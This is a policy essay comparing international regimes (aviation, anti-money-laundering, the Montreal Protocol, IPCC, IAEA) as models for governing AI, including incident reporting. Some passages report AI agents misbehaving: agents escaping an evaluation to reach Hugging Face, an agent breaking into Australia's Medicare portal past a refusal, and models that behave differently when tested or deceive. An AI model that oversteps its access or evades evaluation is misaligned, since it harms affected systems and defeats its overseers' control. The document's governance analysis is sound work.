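For the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that they missed both this deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The original deadline was ambitious. In CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, the drafting committee asked how it could finish in two years instead of three to five.

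In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. If national members support a draft at the enquiry stage, the two organisations now skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They call the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but the first version of a standard may contain faults that members have already pointed out.

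The first standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's reference followed on 14 October. That was almost three and a half years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets out how a provider should organise its documentation and control a system throughout its life cycle. The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a management system. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a system that fails the Act's other requirements.

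The standards for those other requirements were still in development in October 2026. The draft on cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft on logging, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was due to reach the same stage in February 2025 but got there 15 months late. Its publication is planned for May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

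The delay also postponed part of the law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The rules for most high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. If the Commission takes three months to approve the logging standard, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have about three months to adopt it before December 2027. When legislators make a law depend on a standard, they give the standard's drafters influence over when the law takes effect, and some of those drafters may work for companies that would welcome a delay.

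It is difficult to find out who drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee, where they advise on the law but do not draft or vote. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

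These standards also leave out the models that would most concern an international safety organisation. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible groupings of AI safety institutes. Like-minded countries could act quickly and might agree on safety thresholds for frontier models, but other countries would have less reason to see the result as legitimate. A group that included both the United States and China could set a baseline on matters such as incident response plans. A global group modelled on SC 42 would be the most legitimate but the slowest. Dividing the work this way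 seems sensible, because countries can agree on a reporting format even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

### Aviation rules and the right to land

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of ICAO, lets the organisation make rules without a new treaty each time. Specialists draft a safety standard and member states comment on it. The 36-member Council can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority, which is 24 votes. The standard takes effect about three months later, or after a longer period if the Council chooses, unless a majority of ICAO's 193 member states register disapproval, and a government that does nothing is treated as accepting it. The process usually takes around two years, which is not much quicker than ISO, but no parliament has to ratify the standard.

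A state that cannot comply with a standard, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO by filing a difference. If ICAO changes an existing standard, the state has 60 days from adoption to file. Suppose ICAO lengthens the safety area required at the end of a runway, and one country's main airport lies between a hill and the sea. The country can file a difference that describes its shorter safety area, and ICAO informs the other states, whose airlines can plan for it. Some states file late or not at all, so the published differences don't fully show which states comply.

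Other countries don't have to accept a difference that a state has filed. The convention requires states to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew only if the conditions for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state may set lower requirements at home, but its airlines could lose access to foreign airports.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited governments. Its auditors ask a country's aviation authority several hundred standard questions, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the faults they find. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The worldwide average was a little under 70 per cent in the mid-2020s, and accident investigation has long been one of the weakest areas. The score measures how well a government supervises aviation, so a country with a low score may still have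 a very safe airline.

Thailand's case shows the consequences of a failed audit. ICAO examined the country's aviation authority in early 2015, found serious faults in how it certified airlines, and published a formal safety concern that June. Japan and South Korea refused Thai airlines new flights. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening routes there. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. ICAO's finding affected Thai airlines because other governments trusted it and controlled access to routes the airlines needed, even though ICAO itself grounded no flights.

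### Public lists and the reaction of banks

FATF works without a treaty. Its 40 members agree by consensus on 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. Regional bodies apply the same recommendations to their own members, which extends the system to more than 200 countries and territories.

FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluation, a review of one member by experts from others. The experts first grade the country's laws against each recommendation. They then visit for about two weeks, interview officials and bankers, and grade 11 practical outcomes, including whether the country convicts money launderers. The other members debate the draft report before FATF publishes it.

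A country with poor results usually has about a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, FATF may agree a plan of reforms with it and put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, widely known as the grey list. FATF also keeps a blacklist, which has long included Iran and North Korea, and asks governments to take protective measures against the countries on it. In South Africa's case, evaluators visited in late 2019 and FATF published their report in October 2021. FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2023, with 22 reforms to complete, and removed it in October 2025.

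Banks have to take more care with risky customers, and the extra checks cost money, so some refuse the business altogether, even though the grey list does not order them to. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the effect of listing using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine-learning method to select, from many economic and political variables, those that could explain capital flows or listing, and held these constant in their estimate. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of a listed country's gross domestic product.

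Listing may not have caused all of this very large effect, since FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and those weaknesses may also drive investors away. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a more modest effect in records of international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of harm to trade. The two results are not directly comparable, since one measures the value of investment and the other counts payments. Both indicate that listing hurts, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

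The pressure has changed laws more than practice. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It also found that many countries still struggled to use them effectively. An AI organisation could have the same problem if it graded countries on their legislation, because passing an AI law is much easier than hiring people who can test a model.

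FATF's lists also work mainly against countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. Its evaluators found in 2016 that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never listed the country. For AI, the United States would be the most important country to hold to a common rule.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) details how an International AI Organization could certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. The scheme covers all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military ones. Trager and colleagues leave military AI aside because they expect arms control to be slower and harder.

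The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards, for example that a regulator must evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and its regulator, and decides whether to certify the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them.
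5. After a transition period, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to remain certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Each government would usually prefer others to bear the cost of cutting off trade, so few act. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

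Trager and colleagues argue that a national regulator could keep company secrets away from foreign inspectors and respond to violations faster. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building their own capacity. Under the plan, states would agree on the system's structure within six months of a global summit and leave the standards until later. The system could begin with a small group of countries and expand.

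Enforcing the import ban would be difficult. Thai aircraft were easy to recognise at a foreign airport, but a customs officer cannot tell whether the engineers who designed an imported pump used an AI model from an uncertified country. People can also use a model over the internet or download a copy without going through customs. Chip exports would be easier to police because few companies make the most advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of AI hardware that gives every item a unique number. But restricting chip exports would put little pressure on a country that designs its own chips.

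A ban on American AI would probably hurt many of the countries imposing it more than it hurt the United States. The rule that certified states must join the ban would not solve this, since a government could decide that access to American models was worth more than its certificate. The scheme therefore looks better suited to keeping dangerous development out of countries with weak laws than to disciplining the leading AI countries. It might still work on the leaders if they joined at the start, when each had an interest in binding the others.

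Certifying countries also depends on the quality of their regulators, and even one of the most respected in the world has failed seriously. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on the companies it supervised, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

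### The 2026 case for an aviation model

Interest in aviation as a template grew in 2026. That summer Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backed a global standards body for AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged Washington to lead on shared international standards for frontier models. People who favour an "ICAO for AI" note that software is much easier to copy than nuclear material, which makes nuclear-style inspections difficult. AI is also already part of everyday commerce, as aviation is.

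At the Chicago conference on civil aviation, the United States, which led the world in building aircraft, wanted open competition. Britain feared American domination and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The conference did not resolve the dispute and left most commercial rights to agreements between pairs of countries, but its technical committees agreed on rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. Governments could treat AI the same way, by agreeing on testing and incident reports while they continue to argue about chip exports and access to computing power.

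Trager and colleagues want to use chip exports and market access as sanctions, but an organisation that left those subjects to bilateral deals could not count on either. Aviation could still enforce its safety rules because foreign governments could refuse unsafe airlines permission to land, and AI has no obvious equivalent. An AI organisation that separated safety from trade, as aviation did, would therefore begin as voluntary cooperation, which might still be useful but would not restrain a developer that wanted to skimp on safety.

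Aviation also had agreed ways to measure safety. ICAO's definition of an accident covers, among other things, a death, a serious injury or major structural damage between the time people board for a flight and the time they leave the aircraft. Governments also know how many flights take place, so they can calculate a rate. ICAO counted 95 accidents in scheduled commercial aviation in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures. American and European regulators use a stricter measure for the design of large aircraft, requiring that a failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

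Auditors who want to assess frontier AI models have no comparable, globally recognised benchmark. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and, more recently, on management processes, and had done much less on measurement and product testing. The American standards agency NIST considered shared testing practices urgent and ready for standardisation, but thought that methods for explaining a model's behaviour still needed basic research.

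Even an agreed test would give regulators only limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 dangerous failures a day for a model that people use a million times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently.

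Aircraft engineers establish a disaster rate of one in a billion flight hours by combining known failure rates for individual parts, not by flying for a billion hours. They add backups so that several parts must fail together to cause a disaster. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates. A standard for AI could specify which tests a developer must run and how it must report them, but it could not yet set a safety level in the way aviation does.

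Accident data for AI are also poor. The best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rely heavily on news reports, which miss events that companies keep private. A rise in the count may mean more harm, more use of AI or more press attention. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks their models perform, so outsiders can't calculate an incident rate the way aviation regulators calculate accidents per departure. Counting incidents would be difficult even with full access. When OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and reached Hugging Face in July 2026, an investigator could have recorded one incident or one for every agent involved.

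Aviation regulators started without good data. ICAO adopted its first standards for accident investigation in 1951, and decades of compulsory investigation and reporting produced much of the evidence that regulators now use. An AI organisation could start the same way, with a common definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a duty to disclose how much a model is used. Governments could adopt these rules without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and the rules would produce the data needed to set safety thresholds later.

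Developers would have to report honestly, and aviation has a useful arrangement for this as well. Accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation authority, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI company could report a failed safeguard to a body separate from its regulator. But an international organisation could not promise the company immunity, because only the national authorities that would otherwise punish it can grant that.

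## What can treaty secretariats and scientific panels do without powers of enforcement?

An incident report is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, and in most treaty systems the secretariat passes these reports on. Its staff also organise meetings, prepare papers for them, remind governments when their national reports are late, and keep registers and contact lists. Neither secretariats nor the scientific panels that advise governments under many treaties can order a government to do anything. Even so, the Montreal Protocol, which relies heavily on both, helped governments end nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

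### Four people in Geneva, 450 in Bonn

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly 190 member states. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has four staff, who work within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. Members created the unit in 2006 with three posts and agreed to add the fourth in 2022. The convention, including its meetings, costs them roughly $2 million a year. Each April, members are supposed to send the unit forms declaring their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but only a little over half do. The unit circulates the forms but has no mandate to check whether they are true.

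The secretariat of the UN climate convention, in Bonn, has about 450 staff and a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, plus voluntary payments for particular projects. It runs a yearly conference with tens of thousands of participants and keeps a public register of national climate plans. When a country submits its two-yearly report under the Paris Agreement, the secretariat assembles a team of experts from a list of government nominees to review it. The team questions the country and publishes the gaps and inconsistencies it finds. It is not allowed to judge whether the country's target is ambitious enough, and it cannot impose a penalty.

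The larger secretariat has no more power over governments than the Geneva unit, but it can show that a report is inconsistent, whereas the Geneva unit can show only that one is missing. An AI secretariat of four people could maintain a list of emergency contacts, a common incident form and a register of the models each government has tested. It would need many more staff, including some who understand model evaluations, to find errors in governments' reports.

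The international AI summits that began in 2023 had a different host each time and no permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended a small permanent unit to work alongside a team from each host country. It noted that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in advanced AI. A permanent unit would at least keep a record of what governments and companies had promised at the previous summit.

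### How governments tightened the Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the century. Developed countries instead stopped nearly all production and use by 1996. They could move quickly partly because expert panels kept them informed about what industry could manage, and partly because the treaty has a procedure for tightening its limits.

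The Montreal Protocol has three panels, which report at least every four years. One covers the atmosphere, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The technology panel has committees for refrigeration, foams, fire-fighting and other uses. Governments nominate its experts, many of whom work for companies that make or use the chemicals. The experts have to declare their financial interests. They may set out options but may not tell governments which one to choose.

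Industry members brought knowledge that academics did not have. Atmospheric chemists could calculate how much CFC the ozone layer could withstand, but production engineers knew whether a factory could clean circuit boards with something else. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, removed CFC solvents from its factories in about three years and shared its methods with other companies. Such companies used CFCs but did not sell them, so they had less reason than producers to exaggerate the difficulty of replacing them.

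An AI panel could likewise recruit from banks, hospitals and cybersecurity companies that depend on AI without building frontier models. These recruits would know a good deal about failures in use but much less about unreleased models. Unlike an engineer at a telephone company, who could test a new solvent on the factory floor, a hospital cannot test a model that its developer has not released. The panel would still need people from the developers for that evidence, along with strict rules on conflicts of interest.

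Members tighten limits through a procedure called adjustment. Any member may propose a lower limit or an earlier deadline for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before they meet. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change normally takes effect six months after members receive official notice. It binds every member, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Under aviation's rules, by contrast, a state can opt out by filing a difference.

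The Montreal Protocol's members have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, although the possibility of a vote presumably makes objectors more willing to compromise. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

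An AI treaty could separate its main text from its numbers in the same way. The text might oblige governments to notify each other of large training runs, and an annex would define "large" as more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods later let developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, members could lower the figure to 10²⁵ by adjustment. A new kind of duty, such as a limit on how long an agent may run without supervision, would need an amendment. If the AI treaty copied both six-month periods, an adjustment would take at least a year from proposal to binding rule. That is quicker than the usual three years for an ISO standard but slow for AI, so the founders might want shorter periods.

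The new figure would also have to become national law before it affected a company. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a decision by the protocol's members on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. The case suggests that Congress should write the link to an AI treaty's annex into a statute in advance, although it did not concern an adjustment.

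The Montreal Protocol had other advantages that an AI treaty may lack. Velasco and colleagues credit its clearly defined scope for part of its success. The protocol also restricts trade with non-members and has a fund that helps developing countries pay for the change, so members do not rely on reports and goodwill alone. Most importantly, outsiders can check the results by measuring gases in the atmosphere, whereas an undeclared AI training run leaves no comparable trace there. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although no country had declared any new production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

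### Who must tell whom, and how soon

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. The accident came to light abroad two days later, when radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force in October.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state with jurisdiction over the plant, even if a private company owns it, must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident at once, then add details such as the probable cause, the weather and the protective measures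 as it learns them. Each member names a contact point that must be available around the clock.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no penalty for failing to report a radioactive release. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing site, but Russia denied that the site was the source, and no state ever reported a release.

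The International Health Regulations, which WHO administers, have a more precise trigger. Health officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event once it comes to national attention, and they ask four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

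If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO staff may also ask a government to confirm press reports and other unofficial information, again within 24 hours. Governments do not always meet the deadline. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received its answer on 3 January.

No such system existed for AI when an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

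| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge, see the email | 84 |
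| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, so a duty to notify would not have shortened that period. The company found the breach only when it looked back through billions of evaluation and training runs. A reporting rule therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring rule. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

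A deadline would have helped most in the next 29 days. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Under both the nuclear and health rules, the first notice is expected to be incomplete. Under the health timetable of 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

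Australia was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours because the inbox was checked only once a day, and the agency spent several more days confirming the flaw before it told the country's cyber intelligence service. The agency told the AI Safety Institute only after a minister's adviser asked whether anybody had. A 24-hour contact point that forwarded each notice the same day would have removed most of this delay at very little cost.

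The case is also useful for deciding how to word the trigger. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. A rule like the nuclear one, which depends on an event's significance for safety, might not have covered the breach. The four health questions probably would have, since the breach was unexpected and had already crossed a border. That seems better, because governments need to know when an agent hacks its way past a refusal, even if it takes nothing valuable.

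Under a treaty modelled on the nuclear convention, the United States would have had to notify Australia, because OpenAI is under American jurisdiction. It could have done so only if OpenAI had told it first, so each home government would need a national law requiring companies to report such incidents. The treaty would also have to settle who may publish what. While Services Australia was investigating, its head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to agree to say nothing in public without the government's consent. Withholding information briefly gives officials time to fix a flaw, but other governments remain exposed to the same agent if the delay is long.

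Without waiting for a treaty, Australia's government announced a law in November 2026 that would require frontier developers operating there to report incidents "rapidly", with significant penalties for failing to do so. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, notes that the announcement defines neither an incident nor the deadline. A parliamentary committee then asked for clear deadlines and a rule against basing penalties on what companies disclose in certain compulsory reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently. The rule resembles the protection that American pilots get when they report their own mistakes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting.

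A House of Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. It also wants an international convention on AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If every country passes its own law, a developer whose agent has entered systems in six countries may have to file six reports with different deadlines and definitions, and a seventh country whose software has the same flaw will not be told. Accascina notes that the UN has no shared infrastructure for reporting AI incidents across borders. A secretariat the size of the Geneva unit could easily accept one notice in a common format and forward it to every member.

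### Approval line by line

Notices tell governments what has already gone wrong. For a view of what may come next they rely on scientific panels, and the IPCC, the climate panel, gives its 195 member governments an unusually large part in the process. It produces a report in five steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. The panel's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors.
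3. The authors draft chapters. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had to deal with about 78,000 comments.
4. Governments meet to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters.
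5. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating each line.

The fourth step gives governments a good deal of influence over what a summary emphasises. In 2014 they removed charts from one summary that showed emissions by country income group, because some governments feared the grouping would be used against them in climate negotiations. The material stayed in the longer report, which far fewer politicians read. But a government that has approved every sentence of a summary finds it awkward to dispute the science at the next negotiation.

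IPCC assessments take a long time. The most recent full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay written in late 2024 and published on the OECD's AI policy site, says that scientists met in Villach, Austria, to discuss the warming climate in 1980, eight years before governments founded the IPCC. The first report took two more years. The essay contrasts this with predictions by some industry insiders that human-level AI could arrive within three years, less than half of one IPCC cycle.

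### The two AI panels

Neither of the two international panels on AI uses line-by-line approval. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it, and Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared after six months, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each. About 30 governments, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says.

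The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve for three years and act independently of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed the 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

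| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists for each report | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 members |
| Who chooses them | A bureau that governments elect | The chair and his team | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Time to first report | Two years | Six months (interim version) | Under five months (preliminary version) |
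| Frequency | A full set every five to seven years | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| Governments' part in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment on drafts | No line-by-line approval |

The UN panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before governments discussed it at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio added that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems was growing, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel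 releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. A shared assessment may be the only one available to them that doesn't come from a company or a more powerful government. But both panels depend largely on what developers choose to publish, whereas climate scientists have their own satellites and weather stations. The 2024 essay reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15, and that the major developers published almost nothing about their models' effects on society.

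Neither AI panel has the kind of political assent that the IPCC obtains. A government can welcome the UN panel's report and then ignore it without contradicting anything it has signed. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the panel's membership and did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Line-by-line approval, as the IPCC uses, might have drawn the United States in, but it would also have let it hold up any sentence. Approval also does not guarantee lasting support. American officials had helped to approve IPCC summaries since 1990, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave both the IPCC and the climate convention.

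For AI, speed probably matters more than approval of the text. A three-year-old climate summary is still a reasonable guide, while an AI report of the same age would describe models that few people still use. The 2024 essay favours a division of labour that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative had proposed. The UN would build agreement among all governments at its own pace, and a smaller expert body would report more often on extreme risks. The two existing panels roughly fit this plan. But Bengio helps to lead both, so they are less independent of each other than they look, and a government that distrusts one will probably distrust the other.

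The Montreal Protocol's scientific panels publish their findings without asking governments to approve the wording, and governments then decide whether to change the treaty's limits. Disagreement over that decision therefore doesn't delay or weaken the findings. This works because the members had already ratified a treaty that contained limits. The UN's AI panel is due to publish its next annual report before the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, where governments will be able to discuss the findings but will have no agreed limits to adjust.

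## What would an AI inspectorate take from the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies?

The UN's AI panel has to work mostly from what developers choose to publish, whereas an inspectorate can send its own staff to check. The IAEA, which tracks nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, do this on a large scale. Neither can force its way into a building or punish a government. They start from a state's own declarations and then look for errors and omissions.

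### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Its government declares all the nuclear material in the country, whoever owns it, and keeps the declaration up to date. Plant operators record every delivery and shipment, and the government passes the records to the IAEA.

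The records work like a company's stock accounts. Roughly once a year the operator measures everything on the site, and accountants calculate how much is missing:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If it measures 518 kg, the missing 2 kg might be measurement error or residue in the pipes, or somebody might have taken it. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

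Accounting becomes less useful as plants get bigger. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals that reveal tampering, and inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that routine inspections follow a programme, and their frequency depends on the type of plant and how much material it holds and processes. The agency can ask for a special inspection when it does not have enough information.

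In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what states had declared, so Iraq could pass inspections while running a secret enrichment programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit other places at short notice and test dust for traces of uranium. It applies only to states that separately agree to it. By 2026 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, including any they might have failed to declare. It was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol in force, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS.

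If inspectors believe that a state has broken its agreement, the Director General tells the 35-state Board of Governors. A simple majority of the Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them.

In 2024 the IAEA visited over 1,300 sites and made more than 3,000 inspections, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025). It is a fairly small organisation, with about 2,500 staff in the mid-2020s, of whom somewhat under 300 were inspectors. Its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that went to safeguards.

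The NPT exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from mandatory safeguards. The IAEA checks material only at selected facilities in these states, under agreements they offered voluntarily. The five include the United States and China, which have most of the frontier AI developers. An AI inspectorate that copied this arrangement would barely inspect those two countries and would concentrate on countries without frontier developers.

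### How inspectors lost sight of Iran's uranium

Iran's case went through every stage of the process. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. The IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and then a deal under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits.

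In June 2025 the IAEA could still closely estimate Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed several of them later that month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

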